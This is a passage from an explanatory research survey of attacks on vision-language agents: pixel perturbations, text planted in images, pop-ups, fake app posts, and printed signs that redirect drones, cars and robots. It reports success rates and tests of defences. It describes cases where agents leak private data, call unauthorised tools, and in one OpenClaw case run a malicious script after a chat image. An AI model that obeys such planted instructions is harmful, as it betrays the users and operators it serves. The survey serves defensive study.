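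Many companies take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further. Seip and Hein tested PRAC's images on four fine-tuned models that they had not used to prepare the images. On three, the attack's success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the original. On the fourth, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94% to 58% when the agent wrote out its reasoning and from 81% to 35% when it didn't. Both lower rates are still well above the baseline. An attacker who correctly guesses which model a company started from may therefore not need access to the company's own version.

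WebMirage's images worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, such as the next version of the same model, but 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. The failed Llama test in *MIP against Agent* shows that an attack can fail even on a closely related model.

Results on commercial models depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Seip and Hein prepared images jointly on three open-weight models and tried them on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Both models chose the target 18% to 25% of the time, about as often as with unaltered photos. *Repeat-After-Me* also reports success rates of only 0% to 10% for transferred pixel changes.

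Changing a commercial model's description of a picture is much easier. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photos so that models would describe a different scene. They prepared the photos entirely on open-weight models, limiting the changes to 16/255. The attack succeeded on 93% of photos with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Longer reasoning lowered the success rate on Claude only to 60%.

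An attack counted as successful if the model's description was similar enough to a description of the target scene. The similarity threshold was only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people agreed with the automatic verdict on 94% of 300 samples. The descriptions usually matched only loosely, with 73% to 88% containing at least one of the target scene's three keywords and 10% to 19% containing all three.

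Other researchers also found commercial models harder to steer than to confuse. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its attack made Claude 3.5 misdescribe 67% of pictures but give the intended description for only 26%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the weaker results on commercial models to their greater differences from the models attackers can use to prepare.

An agent that misdescribes an image may still act correctly. These tests gave a model one picture and asked what it showed, whereas a shopping agent sees a small photo among several others, with text beside it. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, pixel changes altered GPT-4.1's descriptions much more often than its choices.

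### Why an exact command transfers badly

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so an attack only has to change the picture enough to switch the label. Classifiers trained on similar photos tend to have similar boundaries between labels, and the same change often works on several of them.

A command is a sequence of tokens, and one wrong token can ruin it. The probability that a model writes the whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. One of the programs in *MIP against Agent* was 33 tokens long. A model that gives each token a probability of 99% writes the full program 72% of the time, but at 90% per token it does so only 3% of the time. A second model that responds to the image almost as strongly as the first may therefore rarely produce the command.

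The WebMirage results show this kind of partial influence. In one test on an unrelated model, the altered images raised the average probability of each token in the attacker's command from about 28% to 41%, but the agent clicked the attacker's item only 4.5% of the time. Bailey and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when an image they computed using two models made the attacker's sentence more likely on a third model, which still never wrote it.

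Even an attacker who has some of a model's weights will find it harder to make the model give a chosen description than a wrong one. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four models using the weights of their vision encoders. The models gave a wrong description at least 93% of the time, but the chosen description only 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the model and the size of the change.

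But the length of a command can't be the whole explanation, because PRAC doesn't require any exact wording and still had no clear effect on the two commercial models. Another reason, offered in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), is that two models can give identical answers while storing information in different ways.

Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second model stores a rotated version of this vector and undoes the rotation with a matrix $Q$ before applying $w$. The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to $x$ affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to each model's internal vector, the first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For example, if the first model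 stores "looks like a lamp" in its first number and "looks like a chair" in its second, and the other model does the reverse, a change that moves the first model toward "lamp" moves the second toward "chair".

Real models use thousands of numbers, so a match by luck is very unlikely. With 4,096 numbers and a random rotation, the effect on the second model is typically about 1.2% as large as on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

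Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the input pixels carried over from one classifier to another, while changes to the internal layers mostly didn't. They argue that altering a picture given to a VLM is more like interfering with the language model's internal state, even though pixels are an input, because the language model's natural input is text and the picture reaches it as vectors from a separate encoder. In their experiments, attacks written as text transferred to other VLMs, in some cases with 100% success. Image attacks transferred only when the models represented pictures in closely matching ways, as a model and its fine-tuned versions often do.

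The argument explains PRAC's results well, because attention weights are internal to each model, but it explains less well why Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's pictures worked on three unrelated commercial models. Bailey and colleagues had suggested a distinction that covers both cases, between changing what an image shows and hiding an instruction in it. All VLMs have to learn what a cat looks like, so a change that makes a picture more cat-like to one of them has a fair chance of working on another. But nothing in their training would make the same faint pattern of pixels produce a particular click in all of them.

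## Do agents obey words written in a picture?

An attacker can also write an instruction on a picture in ordinary letters. Nearly all VLMs can read, so this method can work across models, unlike faint pixel patterns that work on only one. Recent commercial models ignore most plainly written instructions in images, but attackers who can make hundreds of attempts still often succeed.

### Labels that change what a model sees

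In 2021, OpenAI researchers found that a handwritten word could make CLIP misclassify an object. When they put a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) calls this a typographic attack and says it takes only pen and paper.

The researchers traced the effect to individual units in the network. One unit responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to dollar signs. When the researchers added dollar signs to a photo of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. In CLIP's training pictures, printed words often name the thing shown, so treating a word as evidence of the thing probably helped CLIP during training.

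Newer models share the weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

*QuISE* (2026) points out in its history of these attacks that words in an image can act as evidence or as an instruction. The note on the apple is false evidence about what the model is looking at. A note with instructions to email someone a file is a request the user never made. A model may resist that kind of note and still be misled by false labels.

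### Pop-ups that agents click

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that an experienced person would ignore. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on tasks from VisualWebArena and from OSWorld, a similar test environment for desktop computers. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The researchers discarded each of these clicks and kept adding pop-ups wherever there was room, so an agent could click on pop-ups many times in one task.

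The attacker had some unrealistic advantages. The pop-up referred to the user's request, which an advertiser wouldn't normally know. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for a screenshot-only agent on OSWorld, and from 62% to 8% for an agent on VisualWebArena. The pop-up also included its exact position. Without the position, the screenshot-only agent clicked it only 11% of the time, although the paper describes such information as relatively unnecessary. Models in 2024 were poor at locating things on a screen. Newer ones are much better, so this limit probably offers less protection now.

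### From a click to a stolen file

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would complete an attacker's task. Its 306 test cases used imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging app and an email service. The attacker's instruction appeared in a pop-up, a chat message or an email, and gave the agent a task such as finding a file with bank details and copying them into a form. Three language models voted on whether the agent had completed the task, and their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time.

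| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4% | 12% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 32% | 37% | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100% | 98% | 97% | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 97% | 84% | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser use | 79% | 75% | 83% | 70% | 42% |

The high success rates against browser-use agents don't establish that agents obey words in a picture, because the planted words were also in the page's code, which these agents can read. The attacks worked at least 42% of the time even on DeepSeek-V3, which can't process images. The computer-use results are a better test of the image channel, and success rates there range from 0% to 51%. Cao and colleagues attribute these lower rates to Anthropic's defences. The rates may also be lower because the words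 reached the model in a different way, and the two kinds of agent faced different test cases.

As in the StakeBench tests, agents were more likely to obey when the instruction resembled their real task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and in 17% when the user had asked for a summary. Claude Sonnet 3.5 recognised about two thirds of the attacks on Booking.com and BBC News, but both Claude models recognised fewer than 16% of those in emails. Emails often contain requests from other people, so an attacker's request may not stand out.

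The researchers also added a warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The warning reduced the success rate for some combinations of agent and website and increased it for others.

### Why text filters miss the words

Many filters look for planted instructions in the text they extract from a page's code. If the attacker's words are part of an image, the code may contain only the image's address and a short description written by whoever uploaded it. The filter then finds nothing suspicious, but the VLM reads the words from the screenshot. Balakrishnan, Chang and their colleagues at Cisco warn that a banner, a dialog box or a document preview could carry an instruction past text-only safety checks.

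A developer can partly defend against commands in images by using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the text so that a filter can check it. But giving the extracted text to the agent's model can make an attack more likely to work. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed commands in transcripts of document pages far more often than the same commands in pictures of those pages.

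### The same request as text and as an image

Some models treat words in an image very differently from typed words. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, both as text and as pictures of that text. The table shows how often each model complied. The image column gives each model's highest rate across twelve font sizes.

| Model | Text | Image |
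|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49% | 48% |

GPT-4o and Claude rarely obeyed illegible text, and heavy blurring cut Claude's compliance rate to below 1%. But once text was readable, enlarging it further made little difference, so difficulty reading the text doesn't explain why these two models complied less with instructions in images.

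Part of the gap comes from about 230 requests that included strings of odd characters, which a program had computed to weaken a model's refusals. These requests worked on GPT-4o 76% of the time as text and 5% as images, which accounts for more than half of its overall gap. The strings probably rely on exact tokens, which the model doesn't receive when it is given a picture of them. But GPT-4o and Claude also complied less with hand-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to persuade a model to break its rules) when they were shown as images instead of text.

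The Cisco team's results don't directly show how an agent would behave. In the user's message, the researchers told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so it had no other task. They also turned off the safety filters around the three commercial models. They mainly measured how well each model refuses harmful requests, whereas an attack on an agent may ask for something that looks harmless.

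### When the user asks for something else

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave models two harmless but conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image. For example, one might say to reply in French and the other to reply in German. Six models followed either instruction almost every time when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed instruction about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 followed it about 300 times as often.

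The researchers think models prefer typed instructions because of how they are trained. Developers mostly use typed examples to teach models to follow instructions, and models learn to treat images mainly as things to describe. In one test, an early version of Qwen3.5-9B without instruction training obeyed 2% of attacks in text and none in images. The finished model obeyed 69% in text and 5% in images. When the researchers trained three other models to follow harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

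The gap between text and images also depends on what the attacker wants. Liu, Xu and colleagues planted commands in documents, then asked six models questions about the documents. Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 74% of text commands to add a line to its answer, but only 5% of those in images. For commands to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, the rates were 99% and 78%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed nearly the opposite pattern in images, adding the line 47% of the time but almost never replacing the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 obeyed at most about 5% of any type of command in text and none in images.

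Models could often read the commands they ignored. They often copied out a command correctly and identified it as a command, but did not carry it out. They were also more likely to carry it out if the user had authorised it, even though the page had not changed.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) tested Haiku 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that planted content was almost as effective in images as in text. The agent adopted it in 96 of 240 cases when it was in an image and in 102 of 240 when it was in text. In one example, the planted content was a false label that marked a product as the team's preferred choice. Such a label is more like the note on the apple than a command, which may be why a model that ignored every command in Liu and colleagues' images was so easy to mislead here. An agent can refuse to follow commands in an image but still needs to trust some of the information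 there to do its job.

### Posts in mobile apps

Anyone who can post a review or comment can put words on a phone agent's screen. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MIRAGE*, which is unrelated to the advertising-slot attack of the same name. They took 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok, and used an image editor to insert fake posts in each app's own style. The resulting 1,111 test images cover eleven types of attacker goal.

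Five agents, built on GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models, each chose an action based on one screenshot and a user's request. They chose the attacker's action 23% to 30% of the time. The average ranged from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, where user reviews take up more of the screen. Success rates varied even more with the attacker's goal. Some goals that a post can easily suggest, such as waiting, succeeded up to 88% of the time, while gestures that posts rarely mention were among the least successful.

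Planted posts that looked more realistic were no more likely to succeed. The correlation between success and realism, as scored by a language model, was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. But an automated check had already removed the worst forgeries, so this is weak evidence about crude ones. Better evidence comes from an older attack, which people rated as less realistic but which succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on the three apps where the researchers compared the two. Flaws that might put off a person, such as a mismatched font, don't seem to put off these agents. A simple detector that looked for such flaws flagged 59% of the altered screenshots, but also 36% of the clean ones.

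The success rates may be too high because the researchers didn't measure how often agents chose the same actions without an attack. They wrote the users' requests so that an agent could plausibly tap at least one post on the screen by mistake.

### Repeat-After-Me

These studies don't settle whether an image alone can make a leading commercial model do something harmful while the user is asking for something else. *Repeat-After-Me*, by Sizhe Chen, Yu-Lin Tsai and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that it can. The attacker controls one image and can test versions of it on the model, but can't see the model's weights or change the user's question, the system prompt or the available tools.

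The researchers ran 100 tasks in each of two main scenarios. In every task, the user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document. In the private-data scenario, the system prompt contained invented personal details, such as a health condition, and told the model not to reveal them. The attacker succeeded if the model revealed a particular detail. In the tool scenario, the model had access to a tool, such as one for paying a bill, and was supposed to use it only if the user's request required it. The attacker succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details, rather than just describing the action.

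The new attack tries to get the attacker's desired output into the model's answer, whereas earlier attacks usually tried to make the model abandon the user's task. The table compares the new attack with the best of four other methods for each model and scenario.

| Model | Tool calls: best other method → new attack | Private data: best other method → new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 47% | 0% → 90% |
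| GPT-5.5 | 9% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% → 85% | 0% → 99% |

The CLIP-based pixel attack by Wu and colleagues never succeeded, nor did a stronger pixel attack that the researchers prepared on three open-weight VLMs. Among the other attacks, plainly written instructions modelled on those in *VPI-Bench* produced most of the best results. They made GPT-5.5 call the attacker's tool 9% of the time but never worked on Claude Opus 4.7.

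The comparison favours the new attack because it could make up to 1,600 queries per case, while the plain instructions got one attempt. When the new attack was limited to one attempt, it made Opus 4.7 call the tool 4% of the time, GPT-5.5 6% and Gemini 32%. So for the two most resistant models, most of the improvement came from repeated attempts and reuse of earlier successes. Successful attacks typically took 17 of the 50 permitted rounds on Opus 4.7 and 12 on GPT-5.5, but only one on Gemini.

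In more than half of the tool-call cases, the attack still failed after as many as 1,600 attempts. If every attempt on Opus 4.7 had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, so some combinations of document, question and tool must be much harder to attack than others.

An attacker can't always test an image on the user's model or know the user's question. Images prepared on Opus 4.7 produced the attacker's intended tool call 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Attacks reused on the same model with a different document and question succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. These rates are far higher than those for pixel changes.

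In every test, the image was part of the user's message. Developers train models to give the user's message more authority than tool results, and many agents receive screenshots as tool results. The researchers expect their attack to work less well on images delivered this way but did not test it. The findings therefore apply most directly to an assistant whose user uploads a document from someone else, and less directly to an agent browsing the web.

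### An attack on OpenClaw

The researchers also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can connect to Discord, a group chat service. The attacker, an untrusted member of the chat, tried to make the agent add a false permission to a file it reads each time it starts, so that the attacker could exploit that permission later. OpenClaw surrounds messages from strangers with warnings not to follow instructions in them.

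In a simulation, text messages alone succeeded in 0% of 100 cases on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 1,600 rounds of refinement. Text messages with an image succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then sent one such message and image to a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script.

This shows that images can strengthen an attack, even if text is usually more effective. But the text in the combined attack also contributed, by making what followed seem to come from the agent's owner. The researchers report no results for the image alone, so its separate contribution is unknown.

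### Simple defences

The researchers tested seven basic defences on the images they had prepared for the tool-call scenario.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Tell the model to treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Tell the model to use only tools the user requests | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
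| Reduce the resolution, then restore the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add OCR text with suspected attacks removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add all OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Reducing the image resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but let through more than half of the cases on Gemini. Adding the full OCR text with a clear label worked most consistently. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the label matters, since Qwen3-VL-8B followed commands more often when it received them as text.

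All these figures probably make the defence look more effective than it is, because the attackers prepared their images against undefended models and had no chance to adjust them. An adaptive attacker could use the same 1,600 queries to look for an image that gets past the defence.

### How hard is the image channel to exploit?

In most comparisons, models obey commands in images less often than commands in text, although many papers describe images as a weak point in an otherwise better-defended model. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested was less likely to add a line or change its answer's format when the command was in an image. The best argument that images are dangerous is that defenders watch them less closely than text.

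But the advantage shrinks when attackers can keep trying. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who spent 144 hours devising them. They tried every attack on six models doing banking tasks, once with the planted instruction as text and once as an image. A case counted as a success if any attack in the pool worked.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
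| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83% | 31% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% |

Putting the instruction in an image instead of text stopped most of the attacks on Haiku 4.5. It made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which obeyed nearly every instruction, or for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which already resisted most attacks in text. The percentages for those last two models are consistent with a difference of one case in 42.

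GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 look much safer in this table than in the *Repeat-After-Me* tests, where attackers made both call unauthorised tools 47% of the time. The planted instructions here arrived in tool results rather than in the user's message, which may explain part of the difference. The attackers in *Repeat-After-Me* also refined each image for a specific model and task.

The protection may weaken as agents improve at using computers. Models seem to resist commands in images partly because developers have rarely trained them to follow such commands. A computer-use agent has to act on the text in buttons, forms and dialog boxes, and Zhang, Baroian and colleagues warn that training for this could narrow the gap. In their experiment, training without any malicious examples made three models easier to attack.

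## What happens when the agent drives a car or a robot?

A shopping agent could ignore every instruction it sees in an image and lose little, but a self-driving car has to stop at red lights and obey a road worker who holds up a sign. The car has no prior relationship with whoever gives those instructions, just as it has none with an attacker.

### Signs that an agent has to obey

An agent that drives a car or a robot may be unable to tell a genuine road sign from a fake one. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "trust boundary confusion". In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates commands a program may act on from outside data it should only process. A camera image has no such boundary, because genuine and fake signs both arrive as pixels, with nothing to show who put them there. The paper's example is a sign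 telling drivers to turn right, which might lead a car around a roadblock, into a car park or off a cliff. The agent therefore can't safely ignore all signs or obey them all.

The researchers tested seven models for both kinds of error. In the main test, an image-editing agent received a user's request and a picture containing text. Some of the text was helpful, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes, and some was misleading, such as a request for a different edit. The researchers counted the agent as following the text if its plan was closer to the text than to the user's request. The table shows how often this happened before and after they added a defence.

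| Model | Misleading text, without → with defence | Helpful text, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

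Without the defence, misleading text rarely worked, but five of the seven models also ignored more than 90% of the helpful notices. Most of the models could read the text well when asked to find it, so their resistance to attack came largely from ignoring whatever was written in the picture. A car that did the same would drive past a "road closed" sign. These figures only weakly support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that models become more vulnerable as their perception improves. GPT-4o followed helpful text most often but was not the model most often misled, and the newer GPT-5 followed almost no text of either kind.

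More persuasive wording raised the success rate of misleading text against GPT-4o from 8% to 29%. Pixel perturbations computed with Qwen's weights worked on Qwen up to 94% of the time, but almost never on GPT-4o.

### Separating what the agent sees from what it decides

The defence calls the model three times. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares that list with the user's request and a set of rules for the setting, then classifies the text as a genuine constraint or an attempt to take over the task. The third call makes a plan that follows the text if it was classified as genuine, and otherwise follows the user's request.

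Neither of the first two steps works well alone. With only the first step, six of the seven models followed misleading text more often, and Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36%. Copying out the words may have made them harder to ignore. With only the second step, the judge, Gemini and Claude followed almost none of the helpful notices. On GPT-4o, a simpler defence that removed any embedded instruction blocked both the misleading and the helpful text completely.

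The full defence did very well on these tests, but the tests were probably easier than a real street. A copyright notice is easy to tell apart from a request to crop the picture, but a fake "road closed" sign can look exactly like a real one, and the judge has no extra information about who put it up. The researchers also didn't report tests against an adaptive attacker. On Qwen, the defence cut the success rate of white-box pixel changes only from 94% to 56%, while ordinary JPEG compression cut it to 4%. The defence also takes longer because it uses three model calls instead of one, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during each second of delay.

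Chang and colleagues also tried the defence on a real robot arm. Without it, a GPT-4o agent ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint in one test and refused a legitimate request in another because of words in a nearby artwork. The defence corrected both mistakes. Each test was a single demonstration, as were similar tests with edited street photos and a drone choosing where to land.

### Making one object disappear

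An attack can also change what the agent perceives on the road without altering the signs. Earlier pixel attacks tended to change the meaning of the whole picture. In one example, a driving model described a plate of fruit and a cat, then declined to make a decision because the scene had nothing to do with driving. Software can easily catch an error like that.

*ADVEDM* (2025) presents an attack that removes a single object from the scene a model perceives, or adds one. In one case, the model still detected the green light but not the truck ahead, so it recommended accelerating. In another, it detected a pedestrian who wasn't there and recommended braking. Both recommendations were valid commands and made sense given what the model detected. Semantic fusion also produces coherent mistakes, but this attack aims to keep the model's perception of the rest of the scene accurate.

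The paper defines this aim formally. Let $D_i$ be the part of the model's decision that concerns object $i$, and $D'_i$ the same part after the attack. For a target object $t$, the attack tries to solve

$$\min\ \text{Sim}(D'_t, D_t) \quad \text{while} \quad \text{Sim}(D'_i, D_i) > \delta \ \text{ for every } i \ne t$$

where Sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning and $\delta$ is the least similarity allowed for the other objects. To remove a truck, the attack finds the image patches whose embeddings are closest to the word "truck" and makes them resemble blank patches. It keeps the other patches' influence on the model roughly constant.

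On 1,000 everyday photos, the attack succeeded 77% of the time when removing an object and 70% when adding one. It was much more precise than earlier attacks, but still disrupted the rest of the scene: the models' descriptions kept 67% and 72% of the other objects, respectively, compared with less than 20% under earlier attacks. On road photos from two collections, the attack produced the intended wrong decision 72% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection and the type of change. For a robot arm, the rates were 69% for removal and 65% for addition on 100 photos of objects on a desk. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a real arm.

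The attacker needs the weights of the vision and text encoders, but not of the language model that makes the decision. This is plausible because developers often use a public encoder unchanged. The attacker must also alter the digital image after the camera has taken it, for example by intercepting network traffic, which is harder than getting the weights. Someone who can rewrite a car's camera feed already has other ways to cause an accident. The researchers leave a printable version for future work, so the attack's success rates don't show how distance or lighting would affect it.

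In a weaker test without access to the target's encoder, removal worked on 55% to 60% of photos with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Pixel changes could be twice as large in this test, and the models described everyday photos instead of driving.

### Signs that redirect drones and cars

An attacker who uses a printed sign doesn't need access to the vehicle's camera feed. In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that make a vehicle's model choose the attacker's action. The attacker doesn't have the model's weights but can query the model in advance, and knows the task and the developer's standing instructions. A computer search picks the wording and colours that work best across many views of a scene, since the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see.

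The table shows how often models gave the attacker's answer on pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs. The researchers added the signs digitally in all three tasks.

| Task | Pictures | GPT-4o, without → with sign | InternVL2.5, without → with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Find a particular police car from a drone | Simulated | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
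| Choose a driving action | Real street photos | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so in the driving task the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. The sign's wording mattered most, but its appearance could also matter a lot. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain colours fooled GPT-4o about a quarter of the time, and 73% of the time when the researchers also optimised the colours.

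Most of these tests involved one decision about one picture. The researchers also ran whole landings in a flight simulator, where the drone's height, viewing angle and lighting kept changing. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

In a hardware test, a small robot car was placed behind another that blocked its way. The models were given photos from the car's camera, taken in good and poor light with the obstacle in different positions. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the car in front, and 93% with the sign to one side. InternVL did so in 17%, 54% and 42% of cases, respectively. These rates count the models' commands, not crashes. GPT-4o sometimes noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that it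 was safe.

Pixel patterns were much less effective in the landing task. A computed patch covering 5.5% of the picture worked against LLaVA 10% of the time, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time. The sign tests used other models, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that readable words are the more practical threat outdoors.

### Notes on a robot's table

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues placed printed notes beside baskets of plastic fruit and vegetables. They gave photos of the table to three models and asked each to plan a robot arm's next action, though the arm never moved. Across 20 different notes, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A note with a friendly greeting never caused an error.

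Nearly every successful attack involved a model that mentioned the note in its reasoning, so the researchers could split the success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{mentions note})$$

GPT-4o mentioned the notes in 35.1% of cases and obeyed them in 76.7% of those, so it did both in about 27% of cases. Gemini mentioned them more often (52.1%) but was less likely to obey the ones it mentioned (56.4%), so it did both in about 29%. Qwen did better on both counts, at 24.2% and 20.7%, or about 5% combined. A model may also read a note without mentioning it, so the mention rate is only a rough measure of attention.

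Ordinary labels never worked, while notes attributed to an operator, the control system or a safety rule succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. One of the most effective notes was an instruction not to use the correct basket, which succeeded 67% of the time on average across the three models. A colleague might leave the same note because the basket is broken, in which case the robot should follow it. The study counts following the note as a failure because nothing was wrong with the basket, but the robot had no way to detect that.

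Covering all text in the photos stopped every attack and didn't affect the sorting. But none of the tasks required reading, and a robot that handles medicines would need to read the labels.

### Distance, angle and light

A sign has to be legible to the camera. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this requirement limits an attacker who knows the system's name but not the user's request. They put text on everyday objects in a simulated city and counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained a chosen word.

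| Object with the text | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills 13% of the image, upright, seen head-on | 92% | 72% | 91% |
| Fills 5% of the image | 84% | 0% | 8% |
| Fills 3% of the image | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotated by 45° | 43% | 36% | 48% |
| Seen from an angle of 60° | 61% | 18% | 5% |

An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so it falls from 13% to 3% when the distance roughly doubles. A poster that works from across a room may therefore do nothing from across a street, though a vehicle driving towards it will eventually get close enough for it to work.

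Ling and colleagues also tested six models on a ground vehicle with a camera. The attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time in navigation tasks, and they report rates above 80% under changes in distance, rotation, lighting and motion blur. An attack counted as successful if it put the attacker's word in the model's answer, which is easier than steering the vehicle somewhere.

Other studies also found that the effect of viewing conditions depends on the model and the attack. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a camouflage pattern worked 78% of the time at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres. It also worked less well at shallower camera angles. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that rotating text halved the success rate on Mistral but made no difference on GPT-4o, where the rate was already low. When Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain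 to their drone pictures, success in the police-car task fell from 91% to 80% on GPT-4o but rose by 10 percentage points on InternVL, so bad weather is not a dependable defence.

Sometimes a person acts on the model's advice. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studied wearable cameras and found that misleading text was especially effective when the model had to give directions or judge whether a scene with stairs was safe.

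### Robots that a model controls directly

In the systems described so far, a VLM writes a decision in words and other software turns it into movement. A vision-language-action model produces the robot's movements directly from camera images and an instruction. An attacker can make such a robot fail without getting it to read anything.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm near a two-armed robot. They designed the pattern by running two models, Pi0 and RDT, many times in simulation, without using the models' weights. On a tidy table, the ball reduced Pi0's average success rate over the paper's 13 tasks from 77% to 37%, and RDT's from 60% to 27%. With clutter and changing light, both models succeeded about a third of the time without the ball and about 2% of the time with it.

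The researchers don't report testing a plain ball, which might also have distracted the robot. But balls with less optimised patterns lowered success on the tidy table by as little as 8 to 12 percentage points, so most of the effect probably came from the pattern. Success fell by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras could see the ball and by 14 to 19 points when only one could.

In a test with a real robot, a 3D-printed ball and five tasks, the attack cut the success rate from 60% to 28% for Pi0 and from 43% to 18% for RDT. About four fifths of the effect in simulation carried over to the real robot. The attack is closer to sabotage than to hijacking, because it makes the robot fail without controlling what it does instead.

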